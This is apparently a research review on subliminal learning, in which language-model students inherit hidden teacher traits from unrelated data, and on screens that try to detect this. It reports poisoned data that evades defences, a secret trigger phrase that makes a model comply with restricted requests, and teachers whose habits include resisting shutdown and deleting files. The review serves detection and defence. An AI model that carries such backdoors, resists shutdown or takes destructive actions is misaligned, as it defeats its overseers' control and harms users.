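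Blank and colleagues found that training on number lists from a cat-loving teacher pushes the student slightly but consistently along the teacher's vector. Under SGD, a few LoRA weights have such large gradients that they overwhelm this push. Students trained with SGD did not pick up the preference, even when they fitted the training data as well as those trained with Adam. The researchers then froze the 10% of weights that Adam slows most and trained the rest without Adam, all at the same rate. The student picked up the preference again, which suggests that Adam mattered mainly because it restrained those weights.

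Other experiments show that an adaptive optimiser is not required. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result. Tang and colleagues passed on preferences in a small Pythia model by training all its weights with plain SGD.

The amount of data may account for some of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues trained students with SGD for the same number of steps on either 100,000 different lists or 10,000 repeated ones. Only the students given 100,000 lists acquired the preference. With Adam, students also acquired it from the repeated lists, so an adaptive optimiser such as Adam seems to let a student learn the preference from less varied data.

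### Implications for production training

Developers commonly use adaptive optimisers, and Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is widespread in commercial fine-tuning services, so these services may combine both conditions that make transfer easier. A company that trains all the weights of its own models does not use LoRA, but it may also use far more data than these experiments did.

The main reported rates probably overstate the risk of a typical training run, because Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave each student the strongest preference. A developer would be more likely to choose the learning rate that produces the best predictions on data held back from training. With learning rates chosen that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to students at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank.

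More complex traits did pass less well when all the student's weights were trained. Feng and colleagues repeated two of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues with Qwen models of similar or smaller size. The habit of answering in French after a female name passed best at ranks 3 to 8 and did not pass at all when all the weights were trained. Skill at counting letters passed about equally well at ranks 1 to 128, but training all the weights gave only about half as much gain in accuracy over the controls. The French experiment used about 91,000 number lists and the letter-counting experiment about 11,000 ordinary answers, so more varied data might still help both traits pass when all the weights are trained, as it did for animal preferences.

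Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on how the teacher acquired it. When Feng and colleagues used teachers with a trained steering vector, 10,000 lists were enough to pass on a preference to students whose weights could all be updated. With prompted teachers, the same amount of data had almost no effect. A production model's habits usually come from its training, and most of these comparisons did not include teachers that had acquired their traits that way.

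The evidence conflicts on whether keeping a student close to its base model reduces the transfer of traits. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on large weight changes strengthened transfer, as did a stronger pull towards the base model when students learned from preferred and rejected answers. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on departures from the base model's predictions, strongest early in training and then relaxed, substantially reduced the traits that students acquired while preserving much of their improvement at the intended task. The timing seems to matter, because the same penalty worked less well when its strength stayed fixed or increased later. Nobody has yet tested whether this penalty would stop a habit of action, such as deleting files, from passing to a student.

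## Checks before training that compare teacher and student

Nearly all the experiments so far trained a student and then tested it to see whether a trait had passed. A developer would rather know before training, when it is still easy to change the teacher or discard the data. Madl uses "screen" for any measurement meant to predict transfer before the student is trained. Two screens compare the student's starting point with the teacher. Coverage uses the change in the teacher's weights, and the steering test uses the change in the teacher's activations.

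### Coverage

According to the theorem about shared starting weights, a student's first small step towards imitating its teacher does not move it away from the teacher. The theorem leaves open how directly the step heads there, and coverage measures this. The developer takes the base model, calculates the first update that the transfer data would cause, d₀, and compares its direction with Δθ, the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait:

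coverage = (d₀ · Δθ) ÷ (‖d₀‖ · ‖Δθ‖)

This is the cosine between the two changes, which Madl calculates over the whole network except the output weights.

The main advantage of coverage is that the developer doesn't need to know what the trait is. However, calculating it requires the weights of both the teacher and its base model, which a developer who buys text from another company's model won't have. It also doesn't work for a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because Δθ is then zero. A commercial teacher's Δθ contains every skill and habit that its training added, so high coverage would mean that the student is about to become more like the teacher, without showing in which respects.

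The derivation behind the theorem also shows what determines coverage. If the teacher's weights moved only a little and training minimises half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, then

d₀ ≈ FΔθ, where F = average over inputs of JᵀJ

Here J is the Jacobian from that derivation, which records how strongly each output depends on each weight. F depends on the base model and the inputs, but not on the trait. It scales each part of the teacher's change by how strongly that part affects the outputs on those inputs. When the student matches probabilities instead of raw outputs, F includes an extra factor that depends on the probabilities, but it still scales the change by its effect on the outputs.

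Imagine a model with two weights. Training moved the teacher's first weight by 3 and its second by 1, so Δθ = (3, 1). On the transfer data, the outputs are more sensitive to the second weight, and F multiplies the two parts by 1 and 9. The student's first update is therefore proportional to (3, 9), and the coverage is

(3 · 3 + 1 · 9) ÷ (√10 · √90) = 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6

The student moves in roughly the right direction but changes the second weight far too much. If F multiplied both parts by the same number, the coverage would be 1. If it multiplied them by 1 and 100, the update would be over ten times as long as in the first case, but the coverage would fall to about 0.34. A large first update therefore doesn't show that the student is moving towards the teacher.

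### Success in a small network

Madl tested coverage on the small digit network described earlier, in which the student never sees a digit and learns only to match the teacher's meaningless extra outputs on random noise. Madl kept the trait, the ability to recognise digits, fixed and varied the noise in 54 ways by changing its brightness or coarseness, or by limiting the number of independent patterns it contained. For each kind of noise, Madl calculated coverage before training a student, then measured how many digits the trained student recognised.

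The rank correlation between coverage and the student's accuracy was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.97. Other simple measurements failed to predict accuracy well. The table shows how each one correlated with accuracy and how far a prediction based on it missed on average.

| Measurement | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.95 | 5.6 points |
| Length of the first update | −0.36 | 14.9 points |
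| How strongly the outputs respond to the teacher's change | −0.10 | 14.9 points |
| How much better the student matched the extra outputs after training | −0.13 | 14.9 points |
| Always predicting the average accuracy | – | 14.9 points |

The length of the first update had the wrong sign for the reason shown in the two-weight example. Very bright noise produced large updates in unhelpful directions. The result for matching the extra outputs means that a student can imitate its teacher well on the transfer data without acquiring the trait.

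Madl then chose five new kinds of noise and wrote down a prediction for each before training any student on it. The predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. One kind of noise contained only fine detail. Its coverage of 0.056 gave a predicted accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to pass on little, because fine noise seems to have nothing in common with the smooth shapes of digits. Madl's explanation afterwards was that recognising digits depends on edges and strokes, which are fine detail too.

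To check that coverage was not just a by-product of another factor, Madl mixed two kinds of noise in varying proportions while keeping their overall strength constant. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. Coverage also correctly predicted that nothing would pass from teacher to student when the two started from different random weights.

These results come from favourable conditions. In a small transformer, which is closer in design to a language model, the rank correlation was only 0.45. The approximation d₀ ≈ FΔθ also gets worse as the teacher trains for longer, with the cosine between its two sides falling from 0.98 after one pass over the data to 0.87 after ten. Because the experiment kept the trait fixed, it shows which data will pass on a given trait, but a developer who distrusts a teacher would want to know which of its traits will pass to the student.

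### Favoured words pass whatever the coverage

Low coverage indicated safety in the digit network, but not in pretrained language models, where a preference for a word passes through overlaps in the output matrix that separately trained models share. When Madl distilled a Pythia teacher into its own base model, coverage was 0.29. With a separately trained Pythia model as the student, coverage was 0.07, but the preference passed slightly more strongly. Across eight combinations of teacher strength and training signal, the student with the teacher's own base never acquired more of the preference than the separately trained student.

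When Madl compared different words within one model, coverage predicted which words passed in Pythia-1B but not in a Qwen model. Madl trained teachers to favour 50 different words, chosen without regard to how much they overlapped with others, and counted a word as having passed if the student gave it a probability above 0.30. In Pythia-1B, a randomly chosen word that passed had a 94% chance of having higher coverage than one that did not. In the Qwen model the chance was 49%, where 50% is guessing.

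The apparent success in Pythia rests on only the 7 of 50 words that passed. The link between coverage and transfer also broke down when Madl used a different base model, as coverage fell by 0.18 while transfer was 1.07 times as strong as before. The words whose coverage changed most did not show the largest changes in transfer. Coverage in Pythia therefore seems to correlate with some other property that affects transfer. Madl does not fully explain what that property is or why Qwen lacks the pattern. The two models store their output matrices differently, but they also differ in size, design and vocabulary.

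A further experiment suggests that the problem lies in how the word passes, not in the use of pretrained models. Madl attached a frozen, random output layer to a pretrained model and had the student match the teacher's outputs through that layer, which separately trained models don't share. For all 16 random layers, the student with the teacher's base acquired more of the preference than the student with a different base. Coverage again predicted which layers passed on more of the preference, with a rank correlation of 0.53. However, the student with the teacher's base gave the word an average probability of only 0.048, compared with 0.016 for the other student, so the experiment provides evidence of the effect's direction but little evidence of its size.

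Coverage also helped to choose between known candidate traits. Madl took six teachers with different favoured words and compared each student's first update with the weight changes of all six. The best match was always the teacher whose favoured word the student went on to acquire. A developer who suspects several traits could in principle use coverage this way to find the most likely one, but could not tell from its value how strongly that trait would pass.

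### Sycophancy gives a weak and nearly constant signal

Coverage might have worked better for sycophancy, because sycophancy passes mainly through the body of the network and not through the output matrix. Madl found that coverage for sycophancy was always positive and about a thousand times what a random direction would give, so the student's first update contains a trace of the teacher's change. But coverage stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 regardless of the transfer data. When Madl varied the data while keeping the length of the first update constant, higher coverage did not lead to more sycophancy.

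The coverage values are not especially low. In the digit network, accuracy was above 80% at a coverage of 0.056. In the word experiment, the preference was strong at both 0.07 and 0.29. The same coverage can therefore mean different things in different models, so a developer could not apply a cut-off from one model to another.

Coverage may have failed to predict transfer partly because the first update is a poor guide to a long training run. The cosine between the student's total change and the teacher's rose from about 0.04 at the start to 0.11 at the end. Most of the habit survives when that shared direction is removed from the student, so coverage measures only a small part of what passes. Madl found that the rest of the first update, which coverage ignores, predicted transfer no better, although with only ten cases the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

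### Three standards for a screen

Madl distinguishes three standards a screen can meet. A screen is predictive if its scores correlate with transfer across traits in one model. It is mechanistic if changing the quantity it measures also changes transfer. It is deployable if a fixed cut-off misses no more than a stated share of unknown traits, including traits in models not used to set the cut-off.

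| Experiment with coverage | Predictive | Mechanistic | Deployable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | Yes | Yes | Not shown for other networks |
| Favoured words, Pythia | Yes | No | No |
| Favoured words, Qwen | No | No | No |
| Sycophancy | No | Only in small part | No |

Madl argues that only a mechanistic screen can be deployable. Strictly, this is too strong, because a correlation can be reliable even if nobody knows its cause. But a developer who screens for unknown traits will keep encountering teachers and base models unlike those in the original tests, and has no reason to expect an unexplained correlation to hold for them. In the Pythia experiment, the correlation did not hold when the base model changed.

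### Screens that ignore the starting weights

Coverage failed on favoured words because it depends on the starting weights, so Madl looked for screens that don't depend on them. One candidate was overlap. If a word passes through related words, then words with more overlap should pass more strongly. In an initial test on Qwen, the word with more overlap passed more strongly in all six pairs of equally common words.

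The result disappeared when Madl used the 50 words chosen without regard to overlap, where the rank correlation between overlap and transfer was −0.17 in Qwen and 0.16 in Pythia. The initial test had used words picked for very high or very low overlap, which made the relationship look much stronger than it is among ordinary words. A screen for harmful actions could mislead in the same way if researchers tested it only on the most and least extreme habits.

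Another screen, which needed no knowledge of the trait, measured whether the words the teacher had made more likely formed a tight group in the output matrix. Its rank correlations with transfer were −0.28 in Pythia and −0.05 in Qwen, compared with 0.43 and 0.38 for word frequency alone. A program trained to combine several properties of the output matrix did somewhat better. When Madl trained it on one model family and tested it on the other, it ranked a word that passed to the student above one that did not 65 to 79% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for a cut-off.

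Without a dependable screen, a developer could instead check the finished student. Madl compared each student's word probabilities with those of control students and looked for the words that had risen most. The favoured word was among the top five in all 32 students tested in each of two model families. The scan was less useful for sycophancy, where it found no single word to edit.

Madl also tried to expose the hidden trigger habit, in which a secret phrase makes the model accept restricted requests. An optimiser searched for an input that would make the student comply without the phrase. In Gemma, the student with the trigger scored lower on early compliance than clean students did, at 0.31 against their average of 0.78. In Qwen, it was indistinguishable from them. A developer who took low compliance as a sign of safety would have approved the Gemma student with the trigger. Madl tested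 only one kind of search, so a different one might still find the habit.

### The steering test

In the steering test, Blank and colleagues calculated the average shift that a trait prompt causes in the base model's activations. They added this vector to the base model without the prompt and counted how often the model named the target animal, repeating the test for 16 animals. Separately, they trained a student for each animal on the prompted teacher's number lists and measured its preference for that animal. The idea is that if a student learns the teacher's vector, the vector's effect on the base model should predict the student's preference.

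In Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and none of these preferences passed to a student. The vector for peacocks had a strong effect, but the student showed no preference for them after two passes over the data. After ten passes, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. A prediction that looks like a false alarm after a short training run can therefore turn out to be correct after a longer one.

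The test gave similar results in Llama and OLMo models. For these models, Blank and colleagues also limited the steering strength, because steering a model too hard made it name the animal in answer to any question, even when asked for its least favourite animal. They chose the strength that gave the most correct answers while keeping such wrong answers below 10%. A test for an action would need the same precaution, because a vector that made an agent delete files in every situation might only have damaged the agent.

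The four animals that failed both tests are the most useful part of the result for a developer who wants to know when a teacher is safe, but four is a small sample. Even if half of all traits that fail the steering test still passed to students, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of these four did.

### Does steering add anything to testing the teacher?

A developer who knows the trait can also measure directly how strongly the teacher shows it. Tang and colleagues compared the two approaches using 102 versions of a small Pythia teacher, all trained to prefer dogs but with different settings. They derived each teacher's vector from the difference between its activations and the base model's on number prompts. The vector's effect on the base model had a rank correlation of 0.796 with the student's eventual preference, slightly higher than in the 16-animal experiment.

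The teacher's own preference did better, at 0.859. It accounted for 73.8% of the variation in the students' ranks, and adding the steering result raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. In this experiment, the researchers therefore learned almost nothing from steering that they could not have learned by asking the teacher. Blank and colleagues compared different animals, and there steering might provide information that the teacher's own score lacks.

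Both measurements were also poor at predicting which of the strongest teachers would pass on their preference for dogs. Of the 102 teachers, 60 gave "dog" a probability above 0.99 on the test questions, but their students' scores ranged from 0.036 (hardly any preference for dogs) to 0.968 (almost always naming them). Nearly all of these 60 teachers' vectors also had close to the maximum possible effect on the base model.

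The best single predictor was the average length of the teacher's number lists. Teachers that wrote shorter lists had students with stronger preferences (rank correlation −0.875). Tang and colleagues attribute most of this link to a side effect of the training, which had taught teachers to stop writing early. The base model wrote 12.8 numbers on average, but the typical teacher wrote only 1.9. Developers would therefore have no reason to trust list length as a way to screen teachers trained differently.

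All these predictions were weaker when the student had a different base model from the teacher. Steering accounted for 63% of the variation in ranks when teacher and student shared a base, but only 11 to 37% in six closely related Pythia models. The teacher's own preference accounted for 12 to 44%. Even knowing how strongly each teacher passed its preference to its own base model added little.

Testing only the teacher is not enough either, because it may not show how much of a trait will pass to the student. In a separate experiment with logit distillation, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned it at either the beginning or the end. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed much less of it to their students.

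### The test has not been tried on actions

To use the steering test, the developer must know the trait, have a way to measure it in behaviour, and have access to the teacher's activations. With a prompted teacher, the developer needs to know the prompt to calculate the vector. A fine-tuned teacher can be compared with its base model on any inputs, so the developer can calculate the vector without naming the trait. But the developer must still decide what to look for in the steered model, so the test cannot find a habit that nobody has thought of. It could save time once someone suspects one.

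No published study appears to have used the steering test to predict whether an action preference would pass from teacher to student. In the closest experiment, Blank and colleagues steered teachers towards writing styles. These styles can count as non-verbalised, because a model that writes concisely or like a pirate shows that style across many replies but may never state it. Students took on only the styles that the steering vectors clearly produced in their teachers, so steering predicted which styles passed.

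This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. It covered only seven styles, and Blank and colleagues tested the same vector that had given the teacher its style, so the steering result and the teacher's own score were nearly the same measurement. With a fine-tuned teacher, the developer would have to extract the vector, and it might capture only part of the trait.

The comparison is less encouraging for refusal. König and colleagues also made their teachers by steering, so each teacher's score is also the result of a steering test. At the middle steering strengths, the test would have flagged Llama-2 students that had barely changed. It would have been more accurate for Qwen2.5, whose students did become less safe.

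A trial on the deletion habit would be fairly simple. Researchers could compare the activations of a teacher that has the habit with those of its base model on harmless tasks, add the difference to the base model's activations, and count its destructive choices on ambiguous tasks. They would need many teachers with habits of different strengths, because one teacher and student are not enough to measure a correlation.

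Such a trial might also reveal a limit on any screen. The three deletion students differed widely despite sharing a training recipe. If chance events during the student's training cause such differences, no measurement of the teacher and the base model could predict them. A screen could then at best estimate how the average student would behave, and the developer would still have to test the one they trained.

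### A similar check for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own outputs and never sees another model's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that traits can also pass through these scores, and tried to predict this transfer. Their students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a second model, the judge, scored them. The judge's system prompt told it, for example, that it loved being harsh. For comparison, an identical student trained with a judge told that it loved being gentle.

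Before training, Kim and Choi sampled some of the student's lists. For each list, they measured how much more the harsh judge favoured it than the gentle judge did, and how much likelier it would become if the student's weights moved in the direction that makes the student describe itself as harsh. They call the correlation between these two measurements absorption. Like coverage, it tests whether training would at first move the student towards the trait, but it requires the developer to name the trait and its opposite.

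Kim and Choi tested rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness in two small models with both kinds of list, for 12 combinations. They detected no transfer at any point in the three combinations with the lowest absorption (−0.070 to 0.081). The other nine all began to move in the predicted direction. Kim and Choi suggest that developers could use such measurements to check a judge against a list of unwanted dispositions before training.

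However, the starting direction did not reliably predict the final one. By the end of training, six combinations showed a clear effect, and in two of these the student had moved away from the judge's preference despite clearly positive absorption. The combination with the highest absorption, 0.406, never showed a clear effect. Kim and Choi attribute the reversals to changes in alignment as the student learns. Measuring alignment later didn't help. In their experiments with animal preferences, alignment late in training agreed with the final direction in only 51 of 102 pairs of runs, no better than chance.

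An absorption cut-off of 0.09 would have separated the three combinations that showed no transfer from the nine where transfer began. But it would have failed in the animal experiments, where some preferences transferred at an absorption of 0.064 or 0.040, and one at −0.109.

The effects were also small. Kim and Choi tested the student with questions about itself, such as "What is your style when you reply?", and its implied choice between the two descriptions shifted by at most one percentage point. They did not measure whether its replies to ordinary requests became harsher, so this check is not yet a screen for a non-verbalised trait.

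### Why a good correlation does not give a safe threshold

A screen with a high correlation can still miss the trait that matters most. Suppose a developer screens ten traits and ranks them from 1, least likely to pass, to 10, most likely. The screen puts nine of them in the right order, but gives rank 5 to the trait that will pass most strongly. The five traits above it each end up one place too high. The rank correlation is

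1 − 6 · (5² + 5 · 1²) ÷ (10 · 99) ≈ 0.82

This correlation is better than the steering test's 0.752. Yet a developer who rejects only the five highest-scoring traits would still accept the most strongly transmitted one. Because a correlation averages over all the errors, it can be high even when the check makes a single error that compromises safety.

How much an all-clear is worth also depends on how many traits would have passed without any screening. In Madl's experiment with 50 words in Qwen, 20 words passed and 30 did not. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless words, coverage missed 70% of the others:

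| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Words that passed | 6 | 14 |
| Words that did not pass | 6 | 24 |

The screen cleared 38 words, and 14 of them (37%) passed to the student. A developer who accepted every word without screening would have been wrong 40% of the time, so the screen lowered the error rate by only about three percentage points.

Even a much better screen can produce mostly false alarms when harmful traits are rare. Imagine that a company screens 1,000 sets of transfer data, 20 of which would pass on a harmful trait. The screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 18 harmful sets and 196 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real, and it misses 2 harmful sets. If the company finds this too expensive, it can raise the cut-off until the screen flags only 2% of the harmless sets. That leaves about 20 false alarms, but the screen might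 then miss half of the harmful sets, or 10. Changing the cut-off doesn't change the scores, so their correlation with transfer is the same in both cases.

To choose a cut-off responsibly, the company would need to know how many harmful sets each one misses, and estimating that requires many examples of traits that pass from teacher to student. Even the digit network provides few. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless cases, coverage missed none of the 25 kinds of noise that passed on the trait. If those 25 were a random sample, the true share of misses could still be as high as about 11%. Any such estimate also assumes that future traits will resemble those already tested. Madl did not search for traits designed to evade the screen, though someone who wanted to plant a habit in a student would have good reason to look for them.

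Researchers have tested only a handful of teachers that take actions such as deleting files or cheating at a game, and they haven't used this kind of screen on any of them. Nobody yet knows what score would make such a teacher safe to learn from.

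## Checks before training that examine the data

Coverage and the steering test need access to the teacher, but several other methods look for traits using little more than the transfer data and the student's base model. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with scans of a finished student last.

| Check | Input | Output | Needs a suspected trait? | Needs a trained student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
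| Reading | The text | A guess at what the data will do | No | No |
| Activations | The text, the base model's activations | A score or predicted rate for one trait | Yes | No |
| Likelihood | The text, a model's probabilities | A score for one trait | Yes | No |
| Data attribution | The text, gradients | A score for each example or token | Yes | No, but it can help |
| Text optimisation | The text, the base model's weights | A written prompt | No | No |
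| Unsupervised discovery | Several datasets from one teacher | A direction in the weights | No | Yes, one per dataset |
| Scan of a finished student | The student and its base model | Words or other traces of a trait | No | Yes |

Only the checks that work without a trained student are screens.

### Reading the data

Reading the data is the simplest check, but in the deletion experiment neither a keyword filter nor a more flexible auditor stopped the habit from passing to the student. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers can predict what a dataset will do to a model. Each dataset contained about 150 questions and answers that changed a model's behaviour, for example by making it resist shutdown. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read eight datasets each and, for each dataset, picked the behaviour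 they thought it caused from a list of eight. They were right in 63% of cases. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the listed behaviours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of cases, but many of its correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. A reader who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. A stricter score counts only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause. By that measure, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Having a capable model read such data can therefore reveal something about its effects. But GPT-5.6 Sol was told that every dataset had a side effect and was given a list of possible answers, and a developer has neither advantage.

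Someone who plants a trait deliberately can make it even harder to remove. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that survived 11 data-level defences, even though the defenders could know how the data was poisoned.

### Looking for a suspected trait in the activations

A model's activations may contain information that a reader of the text would miss. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Ye and colleagues count this work among the interpretability methods that can screen training data. The basic calculation is a projection. If v is the direction for a trait and Δh is the difference between the model's average activations on the suspect data and on neutral data, then

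projection = (Δh · v) ÷ ‖v‖

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If Δh is (2, 1), the projection is 2, so the suspect data move the activations towards the trait. If Δh is (4, −3), the two datasets differ more, but the projection is 0 because none of the difference is in the direction of the trait.

Hadley and Gultepe compared a model's average activations on 512 number lists from a steered teacher with those on 512 control lists, and found no evidence of the teacher's favourite animal. A model can apparently process such lists without its activations shifting towards the animal, even though training on them would shift the model towards it.

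*From Data to Behavior* (2026) instead adds the average activations to the base model while the model answers test questions, then counts how often the trait appears. For one dataset, this method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would name pandas 23.2% of the time after training, while checks based on keywords and meaning predicted 0%. The actual rate was 63.4%, so the method gave a useful warning but badly underestimated the effect. In the four cases with published timings, it took between about a tenth and a quarter of the computing time needed to train a student.

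This result may be compatible with the number-list result, because adding a vector can change a model's answers even if the vector does not clearly point towards an animal. Either way, the developer must already suspect the trait, because someone has to choose the direction or the test questions. For a habit such as deletion, the questions would have to be tasks in which the model uses tools.

### How probable the data are under a biased prompt

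A system prompt that states a trait makes some answers slightly more probable and others slightly less. A developer can therefore score each answer y to a question x by comparing its probability with and without such a prompt:

score = log p(y | trait prompt, x) − log p(y | x)

A single score is weak evidence, but a high average over thousands of answers suggests that the teacher had the trait or that someone selected answers that favour it. Logit-linear selection, the method that produced the Spanish-speaking model in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, uses the same score.

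*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) used this approach to screen creative writing and code for demographic biases. The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but with so few neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22%. It worked less well for weaker biases and more constrained kinds of text.

Each model scored data it had written. When a model from another family did the scoring, every dataset looked suspicious, including the neutral ones, so developers who don't know which model wrote their data would struggle to use the screen. They also need to name the bias they are looking for. The same score could in principle test for a habit of deleting things, because a prompt can tell a model to prefer deletion, but it could not test for skill at predicting the random network, because no prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried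 produced that skill.

A developer who cares about one broad outcome may be able to decide in advance what to check for. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts from training data whether fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned, and provides a benchmark for such predictions. It describes many of these failures as predictable, but not yet reliably enough to guide the choice of data. Its tests covered only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples. A student that deletes files but otherwise behaves well might not count as broadly misaligned, so a correct forecast could still miss this habit.

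### Tracing a trait to particular examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. Let q be the gradient of the model's error on a chosen answer, such as "elephant", and let g be the gradient of its error on one training example. A small training step on that example changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size, so the error on "elephant" changes by about −η(g · q). Training on the example therefore makes "elephant" more likely if the score g · q is positive and less likely if it is negative. For instance, if q = (1, 2), an example with g = (3, −1) scores 1 and one with g = (−2, 0) scores −2.

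Gradients can reveal a signal that activations miss, because they measure how training on the data would change the model. Hadley and Gultepe compared the gradients from each steered teacher's lists with the vector that had given the teacher its trait, and found a clear correlation. But they already had the vector, and they say they would probably not have identified the trait without it.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, scored individual numbers in lists that a computer had drawn at random, so no teacher's trait could have shaped them. They trained a student on all the numbers, used it to score each one for "elephant", and then trained new students with some numbers left out of the training signal. The untrained Llama model named elephants 17% of the time. Students trained without the 27% of numbers that scored lowest for "elephant"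 did so 80% of the time, and students trained without the 27% that scored highest almost never did. Leaving out numbers at random made little difference.

As in the earlier experiments with selected data, the preference came entirely from the choice of what to leave out. The effect was spread across many numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by score and left out a tenth at a time, the students' preference changed gradually from one end of the ranking to the other.

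A screen before training would have to use scores from the untrained model, which were less accurate. Removing the tenth of the numbers that most supported "elephant" by these scores reduced the preference to 12%, compared with 1% when the scores came from a trained student. The influential numbers also differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds, so a developer could not compile one list of dangerous numbers to remove from every dataset. Long and Paulo describe the work as preliminary.

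Attribution has also worked on data with a visible connection to the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that the usual methods need a lot of computation and start from single test answers, so they can favour examples that merely share the answer's wording. Their method starts instead from a direction for a whole concept, such as "evil". Scores based on such directions that take less computation gave similar rankings. In a test on insecure code, training on only the most influential examples produced an "evil" score of about 10%, against about 1% for the full dataset, so the ranking had found examples that mattered. It is unclear whether this would work on number lists, where no single example has much connection to the trait.

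Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* traces a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted back to the training data. The behaviour appeared in OLMo 2 during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked the pairs by their estimated contribution to the behaviour, then retrained the model with the top 30,000 removed or their labels swapped. This can repair a dataset for the next model, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour in a trained one.

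### A written prompt that explains the data

Text optimisation doesn't require the developer to suspect anything. Suppose a teacher wrote the transfer data under the prompt "You love cats". With enough unfiltered data, no other prompt would make the base model assign those data a higher probability. A developer could therefore recover the prompt by finding the text s that minimises

loss(s) = average over examples of −log p(answer | question, s)

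There are too many possible prompts to try them all. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method called SALVE, which first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them to fit the data while the model's weights stay fixed. It then asks the model to write out this system prompt in words, building the text one sentence at a time and keeping the versions that fit the data best. SALVE doesn't involve a student, so it can check the data before any student is trained.

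The researchers ran SALVE five times on number lists from each of four Qwen teachers, which had been prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. On average, they closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's real one. Search methods that skipped the adjustable vectors never recovered the animal's name. Some of them found meaningless strings that fitted the data fairly well, which shows that a prompt can fit the data without revealing the trait.

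SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that barely changed the Llama students trained on them. The same data did pass on the preference when the researchers trained Llama students differently, so the result was a valid warning about the data, although a developer interested only in the first students might call it a false alarm.

The method has worked for sycophancy too. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that matched a prompt telling a model to be extremely sycophantic. They ran SALVE with five models, and a language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training on the data would change behaviour. They did the same for data that favoured misalignment. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the reader could often identify the trait. The reader almost never identified either trait from prompts recovered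 from randomly chosen pairs.

The recovered prompts still need checking. One told the model to avoid saying anything negative about people, but also described it as judgmental about carbs. In both experiments, the experimenters had used a prompt to produce or select the data, so there was one to recover. The sycophancy that OLMo acquired from its ordinary training data, described earlier, did not come from such a prompt. The paper leaves cases like this to future work.

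SALVE would return its best-fitting text even for a trait that no prompt can produce. For the word lists that passed on the random-network skill, that text might describe the style of the lists but not the skill. It might be a warning sign if the adjustable vectors fit the data much better than the written prompt, because vectors can encode things that words can't. But vectors can also capture harmless formatting details, so a better fit would not prove that there was a hidden skill. No published study appears to have tried this.

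Even a trait that a prompt could describe may be hard to recover from a varied dataset, because a single prompt may capture only its most prominent effects. For the deletion teacher's plans, the best prompt might just be an instruction to write short plans and act at once.

### Comparing students trained on different tasks

A hidden trait might leave much the same mark on every student of a teacher, whatever the task, while the skills that students learn differ from task to task. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use this difference to look for a trait without naming it. They fine-tune one copy of the base model on each of several datasets from the same teacher and record how the weights change. Their method, STIFLE, then favours directions in which the students changed consistently:

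û ∝ S⁻¹ · Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the students' average change in weights, S is a matrix that records how the changes vary between students, and û is the estimated direction of the trait.

In a simple example, three students move along only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill. They move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction and by 5, 2 and 2 along the skill direction. The averages are 1 and 3, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are about 0.0067 and 2. The two sets of changes are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ just divides each average by its variance. This gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

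Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait passes much more consistently than any skill and is not needed for the tasks, and if the tasks are varied enough. To test it, they gave Qwen2.5-7B teachers a preference for one of nine animals and had them perform ten tasks. Number lists, code and maths problems came from the original owl study. The seven new tasks were continuing lists of colours, first names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals, answering common-sense questions with written reasoning, and summarising news stories.

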